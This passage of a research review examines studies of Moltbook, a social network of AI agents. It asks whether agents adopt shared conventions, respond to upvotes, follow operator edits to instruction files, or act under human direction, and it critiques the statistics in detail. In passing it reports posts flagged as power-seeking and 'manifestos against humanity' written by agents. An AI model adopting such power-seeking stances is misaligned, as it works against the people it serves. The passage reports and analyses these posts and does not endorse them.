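Legal news seems to prompt agents to speak as a group, but most such statements come from a few authors. Only 26 of the 227 authors made any strong claim, and two of them wrote 44% of the 78 claims. One author wrote 13 of the 28 claims about law and governance. Cha and Kim consider the analysis that adjusts for differences between authors the most defensible, and in that analysis the effect of legal news could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

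The researchers call the prolific accounts "frame entrepreneurs", a term from the study of social movements for people who present events as matters of group interest. They acknowledge that their data would look the same if a few busy accounts had prompts that favoured such language. Posts with strong claims drew no more comments than similar posts without them, so there is no sign that other agents encouraged the habit by commenting.

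The coding adds further doubt. A second model reviewed 50 posts that the first had marked as strong claims and agreed on only 19.

### Parallel output or shared practice

Agents could produce all of these similar posts without taking any notice of one another. Holtz's social graph is the usual evidence for this objection. Of the comments in the first three and a half days, 93.5% received no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first only 19.7% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Later studies put this rate even lower, at 2.7% (Ayan), 3.3% (*Form Without Function*) and about 1% (Price and colleagues, who counted only direct comments on posts). *Form Without Function* also classed 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post.

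These figures suggest that agents on Moltbook don't negotiate their rules in conversation. They are weaker evidence about copying, because an agent can read the top ten posts and imitate one without replying to anybody. Agents do seem to read what they comment on. Ayan found an average similarity in meaning of 0.182 between comments and the posts they answered, compared with 0.117 for random pairs.

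The most direct evidence comes from *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which followed 42 submolts over 18 weeks. The distance between the submolts' vocabularies grew by about a third. Posts within a submolt became significantly more alike in 12 submolts, mostly specialised ones, and significantly less alike in eight.

In the submolts where posts grew more alike, the agents that had been there longest did not cause the change. Agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks showed no significant convergence in any of these submolts. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their submolt's typical content, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a submolt chosen at random. Agents whose posts were more typical also stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4.

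Li, Han and colleagues conclude that submolts acquire their styles through selection, as compatible agents join and others leave. Votes may contribute to this selection, since posts closer to a submolt's typical content scored slightly higher.

But a newcomer could also have adapted before its first post. A person may take months to pick up a forum's style, while a language model can immediately imitate whatever is in its context. An agent that fetches twenty posts from a submolt before writing its first may match them from the start and show no further change over the next 18 weeks, so the study would record it as compatible on arrival.

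In the study, agents' public profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in how well their first posts matched the submolt. Even agents with generic profiles, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", wrote first posts that suited the submolt they had joined. Li, Han and colleagues take this as evidence that selection goes beyond stated interests. The result would also fit agents reading the submolt before writing, although their private instructions could have steered them there too.

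Comparing posts that the same agent wrote on the same subject in two submolts during the same week would help to separate these explanations. If the agent's style changed with the submolt, selection could not be the only explanation. Most agents can't be compared this way, however, because 85.6% of those in MoltNet took part in only one submolt.

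## Whether Moltbook agents change after being upvoted

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks compared what the same agents published before and after a successful post, and reached opposite conclusions. In their MoltNet study, Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to upvotes, posting more and departing from their stated personas. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents' later posts moved no closer to their successful ones than chance would predict.

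The studies measured different things, so both findings could be right. An agent might post more often or change the subject after one of its posts does well, without imitating that post.

### Posting more after a success

Feng and colleagues studied about 45,000 agents that had positive karma and at least one upvoted post. For each agent, they calculated what share of the agent's posts came after its highest-scoring one. They treated a share above 50% as a sign that the agent had become more active.

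They then sorted the agents by karma and smoothed the results. The share fell from about 60% for agents with the most karma to about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking, which had 5 karma. Agents with less karma had published so little that their results were erratic.

The share of an agent's posts that come after its best one should be compared with (n − 1)/(2n), not 50%, where n is the agent's number of posts. If votes have no effect and the best post is equally likely to be any of the n, an average of (n − 1)/2 posts come after it.

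| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the best post |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 49% |

If agents with more karma have usually published more, part of the rise from 35% to 60% may be an arithmetic effect of having more posts. Agents with fifty posts would be 16 percentage points above agents with three, even if none of them reacted to votes.

This arithmetic can't explain a share of 60%, because the expected share is always below 50%. Among the agents with the most karma, the best post must tend to come early. Success may have made these agents post more, but a shrinking audience would also raise the share. Moltbook's active population fell after the launch, so later posts had fewer potential voters. If an agent makes 20 posts and its best is equally likely to be any of the first 16, an average of 57.5% of its posts come after the best one, even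 if the agent never changes its pace.

The measure also doesn't account for how quickly an agent posts. Suppose an agent publishes four posts in one day, the last being its best, and six more over the next three weeks. Its share is 60%, although it has slowed from four posts a day to two a week. A better test would compare the agent's pace before and after its best post, then repeat the comparison around one of its other posts chosen at random.

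### Drifting from the persona

For their second test, Feng and colleagues selected 9,214 agents with at least three posts and a persona description of 50 characters or more. They used a small language model to measure how similar each post was in meaning to its author's description. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before each agent's highest-scoring post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents drifted away from their personas. Drift was more common among agents whose best posts had higher scores.

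The test has no shuffled control, so it can't show that the upvotes mattered. An agent's first post is often an introduction that repeats its persona. That introduction comes before any later dividing line, so the average will tend to fall after the line whether or not the post there earned any votes.

Another MoltNet result suggests that agents drift even without any particular success. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything they had published so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. If they published equal amounts each day, the average for days two to seven was about 0.47, or 0.04 lower than on the first day. The fall in the test around the best post was 0.09. The comparison is rough because the daily figures include comments and some of these agents also received upvotes.

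The data also cover the mbc-20 flood. Minting commands don't resemble any agent's persona, so an agent that began minting after its best post would seem to have drifted. By Ayan's count, only about 2,600 agents are known to have published an ordinary post before they began minting. Even if all of them were in the sample and drifted, and the rest of the sample split evenly, 64% would have drifted. Minting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 71%.

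The similarity values are also hard to interpret. When Feng and colleagues compared posts and comments with the personas of random agents, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than both averages in the drift test. Unless the two tests used different scales or very different samples, the agents' posts were unlike their personas even before the upvotes.

### How Net Progress works

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether an agent's posts move towards its successes and away from its failures. Their data run from the site's launch to 8 February, the day before the peak of the minting flood, and contain 290,251 posts. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of ten and compared each window with the next:

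1. As in MoltNet, a language model turns the meaning of every post into numbers.
2. The three posts with the highest scores in the current window form the top group, and the three with the lowest scores form the bottom group.
3. Averaging the numbers gives a central point for the top group, the bottom group, the whole current window and the whole next window.
4. The researchers measure how much further the next window is from each group than the current window was.

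If Δtop is the change in distance from the top group and Δbot is the change in distance from the bottom group, then

Net Progress = Δbot − Δtop

Suppose an agent's three best posts are about debugging and its three worst are about philosophy. Its current window is at a distance of 0.30 from each group. The next window is 0.25 from the debugging posts and 0.32 from the philosophy posts. The agent has moved 0.05 closer to the top group, so Δtop is −0.05, and 0.02 farther from the bottom group, so Δbot is 0.02. Its Net Progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07.

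If the agent had instead switched to cooking and ended up 0.40 from both groups, both changes would be 0.10 and its Net Progress would be zero. The measure therefore excludes changes unrelated to the scores.

A single positive value could still be due to chance, so the researchers shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation. This permutation baseline keeps the agent's posts in order but breaks the link between each post and its score. If agents learned from votes, the true scores would produce higher Net Progress than the shuffled ones.

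Moltbook agents did not change after being upvoted. Net Progress was centred on zero, and its distribution almost matched the baseline. Comparing sequences of words instead of meanings gave the same result. The researchers conclude that agents have strong inertia and that their content depends on the underlying model or initial prompt rather than on feedback.

### What the null result can miss

This test is better controlled than MoltNet's, but it covers only unusually active agents. An agent needed at least 20 posts in less than two weeks to supply two full windows, while the average author in the data published about seven. Li, Li and Zhou also found that the content of the most active agents changed least over time, although averages over more posts vary less anyway.

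Agents may also have had little to learn from the votes, because scores are usually low. In the Moltbook data of De Marzo and colleagues, even posts with at least one comment and one upvote had a median of about four upvotes. If a window of ten posts has four with a score of three, three with a score of four and three with a score of five, the top group averages only two votes more than the bottom group. Which three of the four lowest-scoring posts form the bottom group depends on how the software breaks ties.

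The numbers that represent a post's meaning reflect its subject more than its style, so they might barely change if an agent switched from essays about memory to numbered lists about memory. Comparing word sequences should detect repeated phrases, but averaging over ten full posts could still hide a new title format.

A small effect could also go unnoticed. Li, Li and Zhou compare the plotted distributions but don't estimate the average difference between them. Two wide distributions can look alike even if one is shifted slightly.

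The test also cannot distinguish agents that ignore their scores from agents that never see them, because both would have a Net Progress of zero. If agents never see their scores, adding the scores to the text they fetch might change their behaviour, but agents that ignore them would need different instructions or a different model. An agent that settled on a successful formula before the test began would also have a Net Progress near zero, because all its posts would be alike.

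The study therefore gives good evidence against a large, general shift towards upvoted subjects among prolific agents in the first two weeks. It gives much less evidence about style, agents that post rarely, or later months. Extending it would not require collecting new data, because the archive that Li, Han and colleagues used to study submolts has 3.1 million posts up to 6 May, with scores.

### Vocabulary, conversation partners and leaders

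Li, Li and Zhou also looked for influence that did not depend on scores. They tracked phrases of one to five words and counted how many appeared for the first time and how many for the last time each day. New phrases were most common during the launch, but neither rate fell to zero, so the vocabulary kept changing. The short study period exaggerates the losses, because a phrase last recorded on 5 February counts as gone even if agents used it again on the 12th.

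The site's average subject matter soon changed little from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Posts did not form tighter clusters after the first three days. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

The researchers then tested whether an agent's writing became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after. The later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones, and the results were largely the same for random posts from the same day.

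This test included only agents with at least 40 posts. Ten accounts wrote about 42% of all the comments in the data, and the busiest averaged nearly 14,000 a day. If such accounts also published enough posts to qualify, they would dominate the result, and a program that comments on everything is unlikely to change its style after each comment. The test also does not cover posts that an agent read and copied without commenting on them.

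To look for leaders, Li, Li and Zhou built a network for each day from who commented on whom. They ranked agents by PageRank, which gives an agent more weight when highly weighted agents comment on its posts. A few agents stood out each day, but they were not always the same ones. The researchers also published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of the 45 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

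So agents on Moltbook may have had no widely known figures to imitate. But the 30 unanswered posts are weak evidence, since a post that nobody read would also go unanswered. Agents on a forum can also share a format without lasting leaders, if each day's top posts use it.

### Newer tests of feedback and copying

A written objection gives an agent more information than an upvote does. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, tested whether Moltbook agents changed after receiving a corrective reply. They reused the sample from their earlier study, counted phrases that direct readers to do something, and compared an agent's next 5, 10 or 20 contributions after the reply with its other contributions. Agents used slightly fewer of these phrases after a corrective reply, but the change was not distinguishable from zero.

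Within 32 threads, comments contained an average of 0.18 fewer directive phrases after the first correction (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.36 to 0.01). But Manik and Wang had selected threads that contained directive comments before the correction, and such threads would tend to return to a more ordinary level even without one. The comparison within agents avoids this problem, but it has so few comments that it could easily miss a modest effect.

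Other agents copy readily, but with little regard for success. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had agents search for a high-paying location while seeing others' guesses. Language-model agents copied more than people or the standard search algorithms did. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.87 to 0.90 for two of those algorithms, but only 0.25 for language-model agents. This fits Kwon and colleagues' results with coding problems.

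Moltbook studies also lack a record of what each agent read before it wrote. Such a record exists for a small public wiki that thousands of agents began using in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) models three of the agents' decisions, including how they chose their names. In each model, agents simply copy what they see. The models reproduced how many agents gathered on each page, how often parts of names recurred, and how each page kept its own consistent style.

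This wiki is a better example of an unplanned shared practice than most of what researchers have found on Moltbook, and it suggests that agents can develop one without votes. A model that reproduces the overall pattern doesn't prove that each agent was copying, but the record of what agents could see makes copying much easier to test for.

### What attracts upvotes

An agent can learn what to write from votes only if the votes depend on what it writes. On Moltbook, votes depend at least as much on who wrote the post as on what the post says. In the October 2026 version of their study, De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the author's karma, 0.46 with the author's followers, and 0.32 with the number of comments. Rank correlations compare positions in an ordering, so a few extreme accounts have little effect on them.

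The link with karma is partly circular, because an upvote on a post also adds to its author's karma. Follower count is a measure of standing less affected by this problem, though successful posts may attract followers too.

Upvotes also grow more slowly than discussions on Moltbook, with an exponent of 0.79 against about 1 on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four possible reasons:

- **Hidden downvotes.** Subtracting downvotes, or adding them to the total, leaves the exponent at 0.79.
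- **The author's standing.** The exponent falls from 0.91 for the third of authors with the least karma to 0.67 for the third with the most, but stays below 1 in every group.
- **Timing.** Comments might keep arriving after votes have stopped. But posts have about 99% of their three-day upvotes and 98% of their comments after one day, and the exponent stays near 0.67 when the comparison uses posts of equal age.
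- **Arguments.** Heated threads might gain replies without gaining approval. In fact, threads with more agreement than disagreement have a slightly lower exponent than the rest.

Whatever the cause, an agent that starts a very long discussion gets relatively few upvotes for it, so agents would learn somewhat different things from comments than from upvotes.

A post's subject seems to have some influence on how it is received. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) related the subjects of 357 Moltbook posts to their upvotes and comments. Posts about agents' own consciousness, existence and ethics were well received, while posts about human culture got less attention. With so few posts, a handful of popular authors could have affected the result.

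PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* reports that posts it flagged as power-seeking got about 1.5 times as many upvotes as others and twice as many comments. Upvotes scale with comments to the power of 0.79, so a post with twice the comments would normally have about 1.7 times the upvotes. The flagged posts therefore attracted more discussion, but there is no sign that they got more upvotes than that discussion would predict. Only 65 agents wrote them, and those agents also had more followers.

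None of these studies followed authors to see whether they wrote more about the subjects that did well.

### How people respond to approval

Humans often respond only slightly to approval, which is a useful benchmark for Moltbook agents. In *Good Question!*, an experiment with 22,856 users, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Within four weeks, 28.8% of users who received an upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who did not. The share who answered somebody else's question was 18.4% with an upvote and 16.3% without. A second upvote made no further difference.

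An upvote on Stack Overflow also makes a question more visible, which brings more answers. Wachs and colleagues estimate that the upvote itself caused most of the increase in asking, while much of the increase in answering came from the help that the extra visibility attracted. The increase in asking faded within twelve weeks, but the increase in answering lasted. If a study of agents measured only the total effect of a vote, researchers could mistake a response to replies for a response to the score.

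*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) studied 11 million Reddit posts over four months. Users who received positive feedback then posted 2% more per day than similar users who did not, and their posts scored 57% higher. Because the feedback was not random, users who were already improving might have been more likely to receive it. Scores also depend on how others vote, so they can rise without any change in the writing if an author becomes better known.

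In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users an award with a short message from an account that looked either human or automated. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or morality, or explained that the award was a lottery prize. The experiment covered 2,442 users, including a group that received nothing. None of the awards increased activity over the next 12 hours, and lottery awards from the automated-looking account reduced it.

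The awards also left the content of users' posts largely unchanged, although only 545 users wrote enough for this comparison. The reduction after lottery awards is uncertain because Oda and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Their main result contradicts Burtch and colleagues' earlier Reddit experiment, in which awards increased posting. Oda and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because Reddit had changed its award system and because their own experiment used signed messages and smaller groups.

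The earlier experiment is more relevant to Moltbook because, according to Wachs and colleagues, it also found that awards steered people towards content similar to what had earned the award, the human equivalent of a positive Net Progress. People may also react more to disapproval than to approval. University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* describes research in which Reddit users moderated their tone after downvotes, with no evidence of a similar effect from positive feedback. Moltbook agents could hardly learn this way, because they almost never downvote.

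If agents responded to votes about as much as people do, the studies of Moltbook could easily have missed the effect. Zero Net Progress therefore doesn't establish that agents are less responsive than people.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

For each new post, a forum's operator could randomly raise the score that the author sees, the post's position in other agents' feeds, both or neither. The operator would also record every post and score that each agent fetched. Experiments with people on working sites usually can't separate the effects of these changes, because a real upvote affects both the score and the position.

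The experiment would mainly test whether an agent's next posts resemble the posts whose scores the operator raised more than the posts the operator left alone. The operator would pick which posts to raise at random, so their quality could not explain the difference. The researchers should choose their measures in advance and include title format, length and posting pace as well as subject.

| Result | Likely explanation |
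|---|---|
| Authors imitate their own posts with raised scores, even when position stays the same | The agent or its owner responds to scores |
| Other agents imitate posts that moved up the feed | Agents copy what they read |
| Authors post more only when their posts move up | Replies or new readers matter more than scores |
| Agents fetch their scores but do not change | Agents ignore scores |
| Few agents fetch their scores, and none change | Scores do not reach the agents |

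Some agents should also have explicit instructions to maximise karma. If even they don't start writing posts more like the ones whose scores were raised, the measure is too coarse or the added votes are too few, and a null result for the other agents would be weak evidence that upvotes don't change them.

An experiment would need about 11,000 participants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 27.1% to 28.8%, as on Stack Overflow. By October, Moltbook's weekly active population had fallen to roughly 11,000 or fewer. Randomising posts rather than agents would help, because researchers could then compare many posts by the same agent.

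It would be easiest to start with a closed copy of the forum, such as MissClaw. Researchers could keep the agents' instruction files fixed, so that any response to votes came from the agents rather than their owners. They could then repeat the experiment on the live site with consenting owners, and log every edit to those files to see whether the owners were learning from the votes.

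## Platform instructions and human operators as causes

Moltbook's operators edited the agents' instructions several times in the site's first weeks. All the agents fetch the same instruction files, so each edit is a rough natural experiment on how much of their behaviour comes from those files. *Form Without Function* examines six such edits, using 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026.

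### From the operator's file to the agents

As Willison showed in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), skill.md contains an instruction for each new agent to add a task to its checklist. The task is to download heartbeat.md again and follow it if enough time has passed since the agent's last visit to Moltbook.

The minimum time between visits was four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. An edit to heartbeat.md takes effect at the agent's next visit, without any action by the owner. An edit to skill.md can take longer, because an agent that saved a copy sees the new version only if it downloads the file again.

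Agents can also copy the examples in these files. In version 1.7.0 of Moltbook's skill file, the example post is titled "Hello Moltbook!" and goes in the submolt "general".

Every posting example in the archived files uses "general", and m/general holds 63.4% of all posts. Many of these are minting posts. *Form Without Function* estimates that the share would be about 23% without them, but it subtracts them only from m/general, not from the site's total. Removing them from both gives about 38%, still a large share for one of 5,400 submolts.

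### Six edits in 40 days

The researchers found the edits by comparing 41 copies of the instruction files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They then compared the seven days before each edit with the seven days after it, or four days for the last edit.

| Date | Edit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
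| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on first day: 32.91 to 3.96 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Such posts per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | Verification puzzle and looser advice on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

*Form Without Function* concludes that hard constraints work, while agents ignore softer guidance until it becomes a step in the heartbeat checklist. The changes are large, but there was no control group because every agent had access to the same files. Several time windows also overlap. The edits of 5 and 8 February, for example, were only three days apart. Between 11 and 12 February, posting surged to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. The surge alone could have sharply lowered the share of posts with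 a comment.

The limits of 8 February allowed a new agent three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt in its first day. Total actions fell by 88%, but posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent. If the other actions were comments, they fell from about 29 to 0.4 per agent. A limit of 20 cannot explain that drop, because an agent that would have written 29 comments could still write 20. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the limit of three, so some agents must have exceeded it.

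A change in who was joining is a better explanation. New agents rose from 24,478 the week before to 68,629 the week after, and accounts that existed only to mint tokens had no reason to comment.

The cryptocurrency ban has a similar problem. Promotional posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that total posts in m/general fell from about 59,400 a day before the ban to 11,700 after it, and that posts on other subjects fell by about 79%. The ban may have had a small effect on top of a general decline. It is also an odd example of a hard constraint, because it was only a sentence in skill.md.

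After the edit of 25 February, an agent had to solve a short arithmetic puzzle before its post became publicly visible. Posts per day rose by 160%, and the share that the site flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The researchers conclude that verification failed to reduce spam. But the share of posts still waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, and verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle may have kept most of the extra posts hidden. The requirement's start date is also uncertain, because 60.3% of posts in the previous week already had verified status.

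The March edit replaced an eight-step checklist with four steps. The new version included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", to which the researchers attribute the 48% drop in posts. That is plausible, but posting had surged after 25 February and was still 45% above its pre-surge level after the drop, so the surge may have been ending anyway. The researchers also split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new file, so agents may already have been using it for several days of the "before" period.

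If the line did halve posting, it did so as unenforced advice. The same checklist also told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority, but this had no visible effect. The share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Putting an instruction in the checklist therefore does not guarantee that agents will follow it, at least within four days.

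### Whether agents vote only when told to

Upvotes were scarce throughout the 40 days, with 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments receiving none. Minting explains much of the figure for posts. *Form Without Function* reports that minting commands made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general, which is about 41% of all posts on the site. If none of those had an upvote, only about 22% of the remaining posts lacked one. An agent that looked up the votes on its comments would nearly always find none, so it could not learn which comments did well.

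Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes over the whole period, and 62.5% of posts already had at least one before the March edit added a checklist telling agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The researchers attribute the upvoting to this checklist. Their statement that skill.md mentioned upvoting but agents never did it until the checklist told them to is wrong if taken literally.

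The evidence that an explicit upvoting step makes agents vote more is weaker. After the edit, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Agents were publishing only half as many posts, so each post had less competition for votes. If most agents had started upvoting whatever they liked, both shares should have risen clearly.

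The null result is no more conclusive than the original claim, because agents may already have been voting for posts they liked and four days is a short period. We also cannot tell how agents would vote without encouragement, because version 1.7.0 of Moltbook's skill file already included the suggestion "Upvote valuable content". It also included a note that owners could ask their agents at any time to upvote posts on a given topic.

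Vote totals do not show who voted, so a post's ten upvotes might come from ten agents that read it or from ten accounts with one owner. Early posts, votes and karma are also in doubt because, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read and alter the site's database until the operators fixed the flaw on 1 February. In March, the five accounts with the most karma had published an average of ten posts each.

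For a cleaner test, the operator could give a random half of agents a checklist with the upvoting step and the other half the same checklist without it, then compare the share of fetched posts that agents in each group upvoted.

### Reading human influence from posting times

An owner can also tell an agent to post without changing any file. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, looks for such prompting in the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they like. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

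CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One whose intervals are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average interval but a CoV of about 1.3.

| Class | CoV | Share of agents, 12 February version | Share of agents, 7 February version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 to 1.0 | 29.9% | 36.7% |
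| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 54.8% | 36.8% |

The later version covers 9,838 agents with at least five posts by 10 February. The other 82% of authors had posted too little to classify. The earlier version required only three posts and ended five days earlier. Ning Li attributes the shift between the versions to the longer period and to ignoring the timing of comments.

In the earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, two findings supported using timing to measure human involvement. Agents with irregular timing posted more promotional content, and their owners were more likely to have X accounts with no followers. In the later version, neither content nor ownership was related to timing. Ning Li suggests that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be so, but the timing measure now has much less support.

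The measure can also misclassify agents that no human prompts. These invented examples show how:

| Behaviour of the unprompted agent | CoV | Resulting class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Visits every four hours, posts on a random half of visits | 0.7 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
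| Posts every four hours, ten times before a 48-hour gap and ten times after it | 1.6 | Human-influenced |

The second agent follows the skill file's instruction to post only when it has something to share. The third follows the change in visiting times on 5 February. The fourth has a gap like the one caused by Moltbook's security shutdown of about 44 hours in early February. Unless the calculation leaves that gap out, agents that posted both before and after the shutdown will tend to look human-influenced.

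The gap also weakens the main check on the method. After the shutdown, every agent needed new login details. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents under human direction returned first. But the returning agents have a 44-hour gap in their records, which may itself make their timing look irregular. The 36.9% figure also comes from the earlier version, and the later one puts the overall share at 54.8%.

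Elsewhere, the same paper contradicts this account of who had to log in again. In the first days after the restart, 47.9% of active authors had regular timing, up from 9.2% before it. The paper attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents, which it says needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did.

*Form Without Function* interprets irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of automation. Among the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of its study, 99 had irregular timing when the researchers counted posts and comments together. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. A script that publishes in bursts and then stops will have irregular timing, and so a high CoV, even if nobody intervenes.

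The 54.8% figure is therefore best read as the share of classified agents with irregular timing. The share of agents prompted by people could be much lower. Regular timing does not rule out human control either, since an owner can schedule an advertisement to post every four hours.

### Where the famous stories began

*The Moltbook Illusion* also traces six stories that made Moltbook famous. For each, Ning Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained one, and classified its author by timing. He then compared how common the topic was before and after the shutdown.

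| Story | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents claim consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Manifestos against humanity | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

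None of the six first authors had clearly regular timing, which the paper treats as strong evidence of human origins. But only four of the six were classified, and only about 15% of classified agents are regular. Four classified agents picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The earliest keyword match also does not reliably show where a story began. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Ning Li argues that the sophistication of this post and the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian post both suggest careful human writing, but language models can easily write both kinds of text.

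All six topics declined after the restart, so the declines don't distinguish human stories from others. People may have stopped promoting the topics, or the topics may have lost their novelty after the site's launch. A comparison of the two versions favours loss of novelty. With five more days of data, the fall in hostile manifestos grew from 3.1-fold to 7.2-fold, and the fall in "my human" grew from 2.5-fold to 3.9-fold. If the cause were a shutdown that temporarily cut off human operators, the topics should have partly recovered after the initial drop.

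There is better evidence that people staged some of the spectacle. According to the paper, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

The conclusion about "my human" is also well supported. The skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and version 1.7.0 calls the owner "your human" throughout. This wording explains why the phrase was so common in the first days more simply than the idea that agents learned it from one another.

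Only 2.46% of posts closely matched one of the file's suggested topics, but these averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for the rest. The comparison is rough because matching posts were more common early on, when posts generally received more votes. Still, the gap was similar in the earlier version. If agents imitate highly ranked posts, a suggestion in the file could spread to agents that never followed it directly.

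### Counting agents and their owners

Two counts of owners seem to contradict each other. Wiz counted 17,000 owners, with an average of 88 registered agents each. *Form Without Function* found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and only eight of those accounts had more than one agent.

The registration procedure can explain most of the difference. According to Moltbook's skill file, an agent registers first and receives a link for its owner, who then claims the agent by posting on X. The "One bot per X account" rule applies at that point. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple script could create a million that nobody ever claimed. The 17,000 owners may have had little more than one claimed agent each.

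The earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion* supports this reading. By 5 February, 22,020 agents had posted or commented, and their profiles listed 18,651 different owner accounts. Even in the first days, then, there was nearly one owner account per active agent. The average of 88 is based on registrations, so it is a poor guide to how many active agents a typical owner had.

The two counts also differ in timing, because Wiz looked at the database on 31 January and 1 February, while the other count runs to 9 March and includes owners who arrived later.

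One person can open fifty X accounts and link an agent to each. The data in *Form Without Function* therefore cannot show that Moltbook had no bot farms (large groups of accounts under one operator), although the paper concludes this. Of the X accounts in the paper, 71.1% had a default picture and no description, and the median account had no followers.

There are signs that some people did. The earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion* found 6,823 agents whose names were variations on a shared base, including 167 named after "coalition_node". Some of these matches will be coincidences, since the method also grouped 125 agents under "Gpt".

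Four accounts provide stronger evidence. They wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, which made up about a third of the comments in that version's data. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The most likely explanation is one operator with a script. However, the later version of *The Moltbook Illusion* found that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which could mean several operators or a deliberate mix of prompts.

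Nobody knows how many people ran the active agents. In studying conventions, the average number of agents per person matters less than the largest operators, because one person with a few busy accounts can make a phrase look popular.

### Thirteen agents on the live site

Researchers can become owners themselves instead of inferring what owners do. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Each ran about 400 sessions with the same heartbeat checklist. One had default settings and used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had different personalities, four used different models, and four had different operating rules and memory settings.

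| Agents | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Four personalities | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23.4 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Four models | 96 to 216 | 0 to 2.6 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Four sets of rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

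Personality made the largest difference to length and style, partly because the personality files included writing instructions. Oracle, which averaged nine words, was instructed to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never ask questions. Contrarian, whose file favored disagreement, disagreed the most. An owner can therefore set an agent's style with a page of text, and that style can last through a week among other agents.

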